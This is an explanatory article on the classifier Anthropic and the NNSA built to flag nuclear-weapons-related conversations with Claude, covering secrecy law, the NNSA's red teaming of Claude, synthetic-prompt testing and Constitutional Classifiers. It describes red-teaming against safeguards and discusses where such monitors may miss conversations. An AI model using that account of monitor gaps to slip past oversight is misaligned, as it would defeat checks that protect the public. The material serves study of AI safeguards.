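# The Anthropic–NNSA classifier for nuclear-risk conversations

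## Why an AI company needed a nuclear weapons agency to judge conversations

The Anthropic–NNSA nuclear classifier is an AI system that reads conversations on nuclear subjects between people and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It labels a conversation "concerning" if it seems to be heading toward the development of a weapon and "benign" if it does not. Anthropic built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation and nuclear terrorism, and with DOE's national laboratories. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, when it was already running on some of Claude's traffic, and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing.

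Anthropic had other tools for spotting misuse of its models, but this one was unusual because a government agency supplied the list of what to look for. The list contained nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is moving toward weapons development. Anthropic wrote that information about nuclear weapons is particularly sensitive, which makes the risk hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone". The difficulty comes partly from the physics and partly from an unusual part of American secrecy law.

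### The same vocabulary for power stations and bombs

Knowledge is dual-use when it has both peaceful and military uses. Nuclear knowledge is the standard example, since the principles behind reactors also apply to weapons.

Someone who wanted to build a nuclear weapon would have to learn about chain reactions, reactors, uranium and enrichment, but people might also ask Claude about these subjects for harmless reasons. An engineering student might want help with coursework on how a reactor sustains a chain reaction and why most nuclear power stations need enriched fuel. A hospital pharmacist might ask where the isotopes for medical scans come from, and the answer involves research reactors and the handling of uranium. A student of arms control might ask how inspectors judge how close a country is to having a bomb, which depends on enrichment levels and stockpiles.

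A keyword filter, which flags any message containing a word on a list, would catch all four people or none of them. Limiting the list to terms used only for weapons does not help much, because historians, journalists and novelists use those terms too, and a conversation can drift toward weapons work without any single message naming a weapon. The cases differ in how much detail the person wants and in whether the questions over several turns are about understanding a process or carrying it out, neither of which can be judged from a single word.

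Blocking all nuclear topics would be simple, but it would also block legitimate work. Anthropic's example of an over-cautious system is one that refuses nuclear engineering coursework. American law has aimed for decades both to share nuclear knowledge and to control it. The purposes of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as listed in the U.S. Code, include wide participation in the peaceful use of atomic energy, the spread of unclassified scientific information, and government control of nuclear material and secrets.

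### What the NNSA knows

Knowing what a nuclear weapon requires helps distinguish a worrying question from an ordinary one. In the United States, the NNSA and the laboratories hold most of that knowledge. The agency maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to reduce nuclear threats at home and abroad. In an annual report, NNSA (2017) argued that these missions are closely linked because the facilities and science behind the stockpile also support its work against proliferation and terrorism.

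Two NNSA offices handle the threats. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation tries to keep weapons-related materials, technology and expertise from spreading. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation (CTCP) works against specific efforts to acquire or use a nuclear device. NNSA's web page *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* lists the office's three jobs as preparing for nuclear incidents, countering adversaries who seek nuclear capabilities, and responding to incidents. CTCP also contains an Office of Nuclear Threat Science, whose specialists study improvised nuclear devices (crude bombs that a terrorist group might attempt) and the weapons of states that are trying to acquire them. They help intelligence agencies notice troubling activity long before anyone has a device.

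This work included monitoring the flow of information well before chatbots. NNSA's *Counterterrorism*, a web page archived in 2009, lists preventing the "non-essential dissemination" of design information for improvised devices among the programme's tasks. NNSA's *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats*, a fact sheet from 2021, the year before ChatGPT, names artificial intelligence among the technologies that might shorten the time it takes to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's announcement credits the NNSA without naming an office. CTCP's remit is the closest match, but this is an inference from the job descriptions.

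### Secret from the moment it exists

Most official secrets in the United States become secret when an authorised official classifies them under rules that presidents set by executive order. Nuclear weapons information has a separate legal regime. Alex Wellerstein (2022), a historian of nuclear secrecy, traces it in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* to 1946, when Congress was deciding who should run the atomic programme after the war. Many of the scientists who built the bomb argued that there was no real secret to protect, since any well-funded laboratory could rediscover the physics, and an early draft of the law contained almost no secrecy provisions. Congress rewrote the bill after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

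The result was a category called Restricted Data. It now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (broadly, the material that can fuel a weapon or a reactor), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has since released. Congress defined the category as broadly as it could and let officials only shrink it. An official who reviews a document therefore identifies the Restricted Data already in it, rather than deciding whether to make its contents Restricted Data.

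This is why such information is called "born secret". The government reads the law as covering it from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Wellerstein, who has never been a government scientist, says that a weapon design he worked out on his own would fall under the Act.

Taken literally, the definition would cover much ordinary reactor engineering. DOE narrows it through a regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules. The regulation lists areas that officials should presume open and areas they should presume secret. Several subjects appear on both lists, at different levels of detail.

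| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear material | General descriptions of the processes and the theory of how they work | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share or need |
| Uranium and plutonium | Physical and chemical properties at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are useful mainly for weapon design |
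| Weapons | Their general effects; the fact that they have certain safety features | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions |

Anyone can read this list, and a careful company could learn something from it, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. The entries are starting points, and DOE can depart from them. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification rules on it. The director weighs factors such as how widely known the information already is, whether it would help a terrorist or a hostile state, and what the public would gain from having it. The detailed rulings go into classification guides, and agencies must restrict even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know.

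### The student and the magazine

The best-known illustration of the doctrine is a student paper. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, set out to design an atomic bomb from public sources. He wanted to show that an average student could do it and so push the government to guard plutonium better. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, told him he would give no classified help, and gave the paper an A. According to Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton's alumni magazine, Phillips found nearly everything important in public sources and made a shrewd guess at the rest. Pakistani callers later asked for a copy, and he refused.

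Dyson later wrote that the design was too sketchy for it to be meaningful to ask whether it would have worked. He was frightened by how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information.

The popular claim that the government then classified Phillips's paper is doubtful. Time magazine described public material that became a top-secret document once Phillips had put it together, and Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis of how the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI, also says the government classified his work. But Dyson himself took the paper out of circulation, the government never seized it, and Lange's account doesn't mention classification. This hardly matters for the doctrine. If DOE's reading of "born secret" is right, any Restricted Data in the paper was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips typed it, without an official having to classify it, and he had no way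 of knowing which paragraphs contained it.

Courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this doctrine against private citizens. The only real test came in 1979, when DOE and the Justice Department tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had also used unclassified sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. By Wellerstein's account, the appeals judges were leaning toward the view that the doctrine might be unconstitutional when the government found a reason to declare the case moot. The magazine published the article, and the attempt to suppress it persuaded readers that Morland had been right.

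The argument about combination also applies to language models, which bring scattered material together on request. Zhang and Henderson think that a model whose output contained instructions for a bomb could well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every piece came from public sources. They add that a developer who has publicly warned of such risks, as Anthropic did in 2024, would find it harder to deny having had reason to believe the information could do harm, which is one of the tests for a crime under the Act. This is a prediction about how courts would rule, and the 1979 case gives reason to doubt it. DOE has mostly avoided testing the doctrine in court. Wellerstein writes that it has used the doctrine to encourage voluntary compliance from journalists, academics and industry. Anthropic's request for the NNSA's help fits that pattern, although the company gave the sensitivity of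 the subject as its reason and did not mention legal exposure.

### What neither side could show the other

If Claude gives someone a detailed answer that touches on nuclear weapons, Anthropic's staff would struggle to judge whether it is correct. This matters a great deal because a confident wrong answer may set a would-be bomb-maker back. The staff also cannot tell whether a particular detail is textbook material or one of the critical steps that DOE keeps secret. Hiring physicists would help them recognize the textbook material, but they would need people with access to the secrets to identify the rest.

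Under DOE's regulation, anyone with access to Restricted Data who comes across suspected Restricted Data in the open literature must not confirm or expand on its classification status or technical accuracy. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original publication by showing readers which passage is true. The rule covers published material and does not mention chatbots, but the reasoning applies to them at least as strongly. A weapons scientist who marked what was right and wrong in a hundred of Claude's answers would have given Anthropic a fair idea of what the government is hiding. A complete list of forbidden details would be worse, because it would itself be a guide to the secrets. Whatever the NNSA handed over had to be specific enough for Anthropic to build a classifier from, but vague enough to share without revealing classified information.

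Anthropic, for its part, wrote that it needed to protect the data of its users, many of them presumably students, patients and policy analysts. This ruled out the simplest way to teach a filter, which was to show the agency real conversations and ask which ones were worrying. Anthropic called the gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work. The project therefore used synthetic prompts, test messages written or generated for the purpose, which exposed neither classified material nor users' conversations.

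### What a classifier does, and how it differs from a refusal

A classifier takes in a text and returns a label. It typically computes a score first, and its operators choose the threshold above which the label changes from "benign" to "concerning". Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones, such as students' coursework.

Anthropic compares its classifier to an email spam filter, which works in a similar way but is easier to build. Email companies have a huge supply of spam to learn from, and any user can recognise it and report it. Nuclear conversations are rare, very few are likely to be real attempts to build a weapon, and most readers could not tell which ones were. A nuclear classifier therefore depends far more on whoever decides the correct labels.

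The classifier also does a different job from Claude's own refusals. When Claude declines a request, the model responsible for helping the user also judges the request, and the user sees the result. A refusal does not by itself alert anyone at Anthropic. The classifier judges the conversation from outside and reports to Anthropic, so it can flag a person whom Claude has already refused, or a series of questions that Claude had good reason to answer individually. A mistaken refusal denies a student an answer, while a mistaken flag may expose the student's private conversation to review without the student noticing. In its announcement, Anthropic described the classifier as a monitoring tool and did not say whether a flag would interrupt the conversation.

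## 2024 to early 2025: Government tests of Claude and the list of risk indicators

NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming Claude (trying to make it fail or produce harmful output) before the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. They worked in a secret setting, and neither the agency nor Anthropic has published what they found.

### February or April 2024

Accounts of when the partnership began differ by two months. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of the classifier dates the start to "last April", which must mean April 2024, since a year of tests followed. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, a November 2024 Axios report, also gives April. But Fast Company dates the work to "at least February 2024".

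The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety report Anthropic published in May 2025, supports the earlier date. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had maintained "a formal partnership" with the NNSA since February 2024. Most likely, the two sides reached an agreement in February and began testing in April, which would fit the March release of Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model tested. But no source describes that sequence, and in another post Anthropic dated the collaboration itself, not just the testing, to April.

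### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The pilot was due to run until February 2025. NNSA staff used Claude in a Top Secret cloud from Amazon Web Services, which already had a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models of its time) in a top secret environment.

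The location mattered because a weapons specialist's questions can reveal secrets by showing which details the specialist thinks matter. On a Top Secret system, the testers could ask such questions and compare Claude's answers with classified information. A model does not learn from a conversation unless its developer later trains it on the text, so the sessions alone put no secrets into the public version of Claude.

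According to Axios, the testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the models for purposes such as developing weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke of outputs that could represent "nuclear or radiological risks". Radiological risks come from radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as with a dirty bomb. Smith's role is also some evidence that the agency's counterterrorism office, CTCP, ran the tests, since Smith was the official who commented on them.

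The government did the red teaming itself because the subject is sensitive, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The NNSA adapted methods that Anthropic contributed from its work on other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't describe the adapted methods, but its system card describes its biology tests. In those, specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days in long conversations with Claude, using both the standard model and a version without its safeguards. Testing the unguarded version is useful because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a later user may find a way around the refusal. Anthropic's descriptions of the nuclear tests don't mention whether the NNSA also had an unguarded version.

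Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the pilot, because a success would have helped it sell to other agencies. A week before it disclosed the tests, it had launched a partnership with Amazon and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios' later report *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the purpose of the NNSA partnership as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The commercial interest is no reason to distrust the tests, which government staff carried out.

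### Unpublished results

Anthropic withheld the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work. The system card covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph, with no figures. It gives the public more detail on biological risk, including the results of a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

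According to the same paragraph, Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and received "only high-level metrics and guidance" from the NNSA. Its view of how dangerous Claude is in this field therefore rests largely on a summary from the government. In 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Because the NNSA passed on so little, Anthropic probably had more to share about how to organise such tests than about what Claude had revealed.

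Anthropic and the NNSA could have built the classifier as a precaution against future models, so their later decision to build it doesn't show that Claude had given the testers anything dangerous. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that current models were below the thresholds at which it would consider the risk to national security substantially higher, but the detailed evidence in that post concerns biology and cybersecurity. Critics later questioned the tests, arguing that probing a model that has never had access to secret data proves little.

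### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

The tests began as a voluntary arrangement. Six months later the government gave the NNSA a standing duty to do this kind of work. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, the lead for unclassified testing of frontier models before release, but it reserved nuclear risk for the Department of Energy. The department was to act mainly through the NNSA, with these deadlines:

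| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 | Use it to complete first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of getting access at a suitable classification level |
| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Report the findings to the President, and recommend whether any problem needs correcting |

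The memorandum called for facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. It also called for automated evaluations, an interface for human red teamers, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into government facilities quickly and securely. The evaluations were to cover unmodified models and, where appropriate, models that the testers had modified to perform better. Much of this would have turned a one-off pilot with a single company into a routine the NNSA could repeat with any willing developer. The Department of Energy's response, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), described the NNSA as leading this testing for the whole government.

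In November 2024, Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. The work with Anthropic continued through at least the first months of the new administration. In March 2025, after the planned end of the pilot, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA was still evaluating Claude, and it repeated this in August. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place for more than a year.

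The mandate ended on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

The public text of the new memorandum does not require the NNSA to test models for nuclear risk. Under the closest provision, the Secretary of Energy and several defence and intelligence officials must form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. The partnerships' stated aim, however, is to protect American AI technology, for example from rivals who copy a model by training on its outputs. Testing whether a chatbot helps a bomb-maker has a different aim, although an official could perhaps justify such a test under the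 same provision. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which might cover testing models for nuclear risk.

Agencies can still run such tests after the repeal. The new memorandum leaves their legal authority intact, and the NNSA had tested Claude for six months before NSM-25 was issued. Without the mandate, however, testing depends on the agency's priorities and its relations with each company. Anthropic's relations with the government broke down in 2026.

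### From a year of tests to a list

Tests of this kind can show that a model is dangerous, but they don't stop people from misusing it afterwards. To address misuse, Anthropic needed something it could apply to ordinary conversations on its own systems, which the NNSA would not be monitoring.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. Axios reported that the agency developed the list during the year of red teaming, and Anthropic wrote that work on safeguards began after that year. If testing started in April 2024, Anthropic probably received the list in the spring of 2025. The system card from May 2025 already mentions the joint development of "targeted safety measures".

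Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has explained how the testers' experience shaped the list of risk indicators, but it would have helped. The NNSA's specialists already knew what a weapons programme needs. Playing the part of someone seeking a weapon would also have shown them how such a person might approach a chatbot, and when a general discussion starts to look like a request for practical help. However, the testers were only imitating bomb-makers, and real ones may behave differently.

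### "Controlled but not classified"

Anthropic's announcement said only that the list was developed "at a classification level" that allowed the NNSA to share it. In October 2025, Marina Favaro, who led the company's work on national security policy, told WIRED that the list was "controlled but not classified".

In US practice this describes an official category between secret and public. Since 2010 the government has had a common system for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which replaced the different labels that agencies had invented for themselves. It covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect, such as tax records and details of security at power stations.

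Most CUI requires no security clearance, whereas a person normally needs both a clearance and a need to know to see Restricted Data. An agency may share CUI with people outside government if this serves a lawful government purpose, usually under an agreement that requires them to protect it. Anthropic's staff could therefore keep the list on company premises and work with it, but they could not publish it or share it freely.

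Some kinds of CUI have stricter rules. One that might apply here is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a category in the Atomic Energy Act that includes certain weapons information the government has removed from Restricted Data. Only people who need it for official duties or DOE-authorised work may have routine access, and the government can fine those who disclose it. Export controls also apply to some unclassified nuclear information and can stop an American company from showing it to its foreign employees.

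Favaro did not say which of these rules applies to the list, and neither its exact marking nor its contents are public. She might have meant "controlled" in an everyday sense, although the phrase closely matches the official category.

Although the list contains no secrets, one reason to withhold it is that a person who knew the indicators could try to avoid them. Another is the argument about combination from the *Progressive* case. The full list would show what the government's specialists consider worth watching, even if each indicator were unremarkable on its own.

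### What the list gains and loses

The main benefit of an unclassified list is that people without clearances can use it on commercial systems. If the indicators had been classified, Anthropic could have run the classifier only on secure government-approved systems and would have had to send users' conversations there for checking, which few users would have welcomed. The unclassified status also makes it possible to offer the method to other developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). A company that wanted the list itself would presumably still need the NNSA's approval.

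The indicators should also last longer than findings about a particular model's weaknesses, because they describe what a worrying conversation looks like. A finding that Claude 3 Sonnet answered a certain question badly became useless once Anthropic retired that model. The indicators should apply to other companies' chatbots as well.

The NNSA had to leave out of the list whatever it could not declassify, which probably included some of the best evidence. For example, a certain detail might matter only to people who are building a weapon, and that fact might itself be secret. A cleared specialist would see a question about the detail as an excellent warning sign, but the NNSA could not list it without revealing why the detail mattered. The classifier may miss a conversation that includes such a question if nothing else in it looks suspicious. These conversations would also tend to come from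 people who already know a good deal, so the list probably works better against beginners than against experts.

The list also doesn't help Anthropic's staff judge whether Claude's answers are correct. The classifier can therefore measure something closer to a user's apparent purpose than to uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other sources.

Anthropic's staff may also lack the reasons behind the indicators. A specialist who knows why a topic is worrying can recognise the same danger in unfamiliar wording or in a technique that nobody had thought of when the list was written. Someone who has only the list has to guess what each item covers, and may interpret it too broadly or too narrowly. The NNSA could correct such mistakes by checking the classifier's labels, and revise the list as models and their users change. Anthropic's announcement describes such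 checks during development but does not mention a schedule for updating the indicators.

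## 2025: Turning the list into a classifier

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams built the classifier from the NNSA's list, and the agency checked the classifier's results on synthetic prompts. If the list arrived in the spring of 2025, the teams had only a few months, because the classifier was running on some of Claude's traffic by 21 August. Anthropic has published the order of the steps but very little about the classifier itself.

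### The development cycle

The table lists the published steps and what each side could see. Anthropic did not describe access in this much detail, so some entries are inferences from the limits both sides worked under.

| Step | What Anthropic could see | What the NNSA could see |
|---|---|---|
| The NNSA hands over its risk indicators | The list, but not the classified knowledge behind it | The list and the classified knowledge |
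| Anthropic turns the list into a classifier | The whole design | Not disclosed |
| The NNSA supplies example prompts, and Anthropic uses them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign | The examples and all the synthetic prompts | Its own examples |
| Anthropic runs the synthetic prompts through the classifier | Every score | The results, presumably with the prompts |
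| The NNSA checks the scores against the expected labels | The agency's feedback | The scores, the labels and any classified reason to disagree |
| Anthropic refines its approach and repeats the cycle | The changes it makes | The results of the next round |

FedScoop reported that the teams used more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic did not say how many rounds they ran or whether each round used new prompts. If the teams reused prompts, the classifier could have improved on those without improving much on others. Anthropic also credits DOE's national laboratories as co-developers but has not said what they did.

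Anthropic said it repeated the cycle "to improve precision". Technically, precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning, so the later rounds may have been mainly for removing false alarms. Anthropic may also have used the word loosely.

It is unclear who decided the expected labels. Anthropic wrote that the NNSA confirmed that the scores matched them, but Anthropic could have made that comparison alone, since it takes no knowledge of weapons. The agency's expertise would matter only if its staff also judged whether the labels were right. FedScoop's account, in which the agency confirmed whether the classifier's evaluations were correct, suggests that they did. Alternatively, the labels may have come from the NNSA's own examples, with each synthetic prompt taking the label of the example it was based on. Either way, the agency would have influenced the labels, but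 in the second case a carelessly written synthetic prompt could have differed in meaning from its example and still kept the same label.

### Test messages that both sides could read

Because the synthetic prompts contained no user data or secrets, staff on both sides could look at the same message and discuss whether the classifier had labelled it correctly.

The NNSA also revealed little by checking the labels. Unlike marking Claude's answers right or wrong, calling a question "concerning" reveals only that the agency would worry about someone who asked it. Labels on many similar questions could still gradually show which details the agency cares about most. The agency could limit this risk by choosing its examples carefully and not explaining its corrections.

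Synthetic prompts are limited to what their writers think of. If neither the NNSA's examples nor Anthropic's variations included a certain way of asking about weapons, the test could not show whether the classifier would detect it, even if the two sides agreed closely.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

In its short announcement, Anthropic referred readers to a longer post for "full details", but that post leaves out four design choices that an outside engineer would need to know.

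Anthropic has not named the model underlying the classifier or said how large it is. A larger model can usually make finer distinctions but takes more time and computing power. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the stricter protections the company introduced that May. It distinguishes real-time classifiers, which can stop an answer while Claude is producing it, from offline monitoring, which can use stronger classifiers because no user is waiting. The nuclear classifier has features of both, since Anthropic says it works in real time but also describes its job as monitoring.

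OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two free classification models, explains two common ways to turn a written policy into a classifier. A developer can train a model on thousands of labelled examples. The resulting classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. Alternatively, the developer can give a capable model the policy along with each text to be judged. This lets the developer change the policy without retraining the model, but each judgement is slower and more expensive. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform its policy-reading models.

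Anthropic wrote only that its teams "turned that list into a classifier", which could describe either method. Two press accounts were more specific. Axios reported that Anthropic used a "list of synthetic prompts to train and test" the classifier. This confuses the NNSA's list of indicators with the prompts, which Anthropic describes only as test material. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic, NNSA Develop AI Tool to Flag Nuclear Risk Conversations* (2025) says that the model "was trained on" the list, but it closely follows FedScoop's article, which says only that the system was based on the list. Axios may have learned something from Anthropic that the company did not publish, but neither the Axios article nor the CDO Magazine article is good evidence of training.

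Anthropic could have trained the classifier even though about 300 prompts would be a small training set by the standards OpenAI describes. If it did, it probably generated many more examples than it has mentioned. A classifier that instead reads the indicators each time needs some version of that controlled text on the systems that check Claude's traffic. With a trained classifier, the list would be easier to secure because the text could stay with the few people who prepare the examples, but Anthropic would have to retrain the classifier whenever the NNSA changed the list.

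Anthropic refers to the classifier's "scores", so there is probably a threshold for flagging conversations, but the company hasn't published it or explained how it was chosen. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many false alarms Anthropic was willing to accept to catch one more dangerous conversation.

It is unclear whether the classifier reads users' messages, Claude's answers or both. Anthropic describes it as labelling queries, conversations and exchanges, and calls the test items prompts. FedScoop describes a tool for detecting what AI systems "output". A classifier that reads only users' messages can detect what they seem to want, but not whether Claude refused or gave a detailed answer. One that reads only Claude's answers may miss what a vague answer refers to. Reading the whole conversation would help most with questions that become worrying only in sequence. Anthropic uses the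 word "conversations" most often, which makes whole conversations the most likely input, but the company may not have chosen its words with this question in mind.

### A documented method: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described in detail how it built other classifiers from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for building filters that stop Claude from giving out dangerous information. It was published in January 2025, probably a few months before the NNSA's list reached Anthropic. By May, the company was using such filters against a narrow class of information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has not said that it used this method with the NNSA's list, though that is a natural guess. Nor has it said how the new classifier relates to the filters it already had.

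The method starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The harmful ones include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

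A language model then writes questions that cover all the categories, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. For this step Sharma and colleagues used a model without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, since an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals. The developers translate and rephrase the examples so that the classifier doesn't learn to depend on one language or style. They also add harmless questions from outside contractors rather than from Claude's users, so this project, like the nuclear one, used no private conversations.

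Finally, the developers fine-tune a language model, which means they train an existing model further for a particular task. Sharma and colleagues made two classifiers. One reads the user's message and predicts its label. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. During training, the developers compare each estimate with the label of the complete answer, which teaches the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

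Sharma and colleagues had first tried prompting models to act as classifiers, without fine-tuning them. They preferred fine-tuning because it let them correct weaknesses systematically and could greatly reduce the computation needed. Anthropic would have had the same reasons to fine-tune the nuclear classifier, though reducing computation would have mattered less for a tool that monitored only a percentage of traffic.

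In automated tests with the chemical-weapons rules, the classifiers raised the share of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards that it refused from 14% to more than 95%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. Written rules and synthetic examples can evidently produce a working filter, at least when the developers know the reasons for the rules. Anthropic's staff may not have known the reasons for the NNSA's indicators. Mistakes also have different consequences, because these filters block answers, whereas Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as a monitor.

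### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) revised the method too late to affect the nuclear classifier announced in August 2025, but its results are relevant to two of the choices that Anthropic has not disclosed.

They replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that reads each answer together with the question, because an answer that looks innocent alone may mean something different in context. In tests by human red teamers, the older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new one had 2 in 226,000, which is about half the rate. Two failures are too few for a firm comparison, but a later version that also read both sides had 5 failures in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate, which makes the improvement more believable. If the nuclear classifier reads only users' messages, it probably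 misses some conversations that it would catch if it read the answers too.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how developers can choose a threshold. They ran the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of them. This fixes the approximate number of false alarms in advance. Anthropic could have set the nuclear threshold in a similar way, but it would have needed more than hundreds of synthetic prompts to reliably measure a rate as low as one in a thousand.

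Reading both sides of a conversation with the same classifier took about 50% more computing power than the older system. To reduce this, the developers added a first classifier that needs less computing power, checks all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. In an early version of the system, the first classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. For the final version, the developers replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude already computes while writing an answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic and added roughly 1% to the computing power required.

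OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations about biology and self-harm, and a slower model to judge them. A similar arrangement would suit nuclear monitoring, since few conversations are about nuclear subjects.

### How a borderline case changes a rule

All these methods depend heavily on the quality of the written rules. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for avoiding needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier built from a constitution, similarly argues that rules must describe legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a category such as "violence" contains both. Its developers therefore wrote protections for journalism, historical discussion and general education into their rules before generating any examples. The NNSA's list was meant to separate weapons development from energy, medicine and policy,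 but it may consist only of warning signs. If so, Anthropic would have had to write the descriptions of harmless conversations itself.

An invented example shows how testing can improve such a rule. Suppose an indicator reads "interest in nuclear smuggling". Anthropic generates one prompt in which a student asks why ports check cargo for radiation, and another in which someone wants help secretly moving nuclear material across a border. The classifier correctly labels the first "benign" and the second "concerning".

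Then Anthropic tries a prompt in which a journalist asks how police uncovered a smuggling ring in the 1990s. The classifier flags it because the journalist shows an interest in smuggling, which the rule says to flag. The NNSA's reviewer agrees with Anthropic that the question is harmless. Anthropic narrows the indicator to "seeks help obtaining or moving nuclear material outside official controls" and adds a permitted category for the history and reporting of past cases.

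In the next round, the journalist asks which of the weaknesses the smugglers used still exist. The question is about a past case, so the new category seems to allow it, but a good answer would help a smuggler. Anthropic's staff might reasonably have expected the label "benign", but the reviewer marks it "concerning". Anthropic then limits the permitted category to how past cases happened and came to light. The reviewer does not have to reveal whether any of the weaknesses remain. The revised rule also depends on what the person asks for rather than on a claim to be a journalist, which the classifier cannot check.

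Rules grow longer in this way. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes definitions in which every rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise be undecided. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long, and a model reads all of it for each conversation. Anthropic could add the sentence about current weaknesses to a classifier of that kind and test it the same day. If it used a trained classifier instead, it would have to generate new examples on both sides of the revised line, retrain the model, and check that the student's question about cargo was still labeled benign.

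## August 2025: The published test results and what they can show

Anthropic published three figures from what it called preliminary testing on synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and had no false positives among the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's short announcement gave only the overall accuracy, rounded to 96%, and several news reports led with that figure. Overall accuracy is the least informative of the three because it depends heavily on how many prompts of each type the test contained.

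### Working out the counts

Anthropic wrote that it tested the classifier on "hundreds" of prompts, and FedScoop put the number at more than 300. Neither gave the split between concerning and benign prompts in its text, but it can be inferred from the percentages.

Since the classifier flagged no benign prompts, all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts (100 minus 94.8) and 3.8% of all prompts (100 minus 96.2). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives the share of the test that was concerning:

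0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

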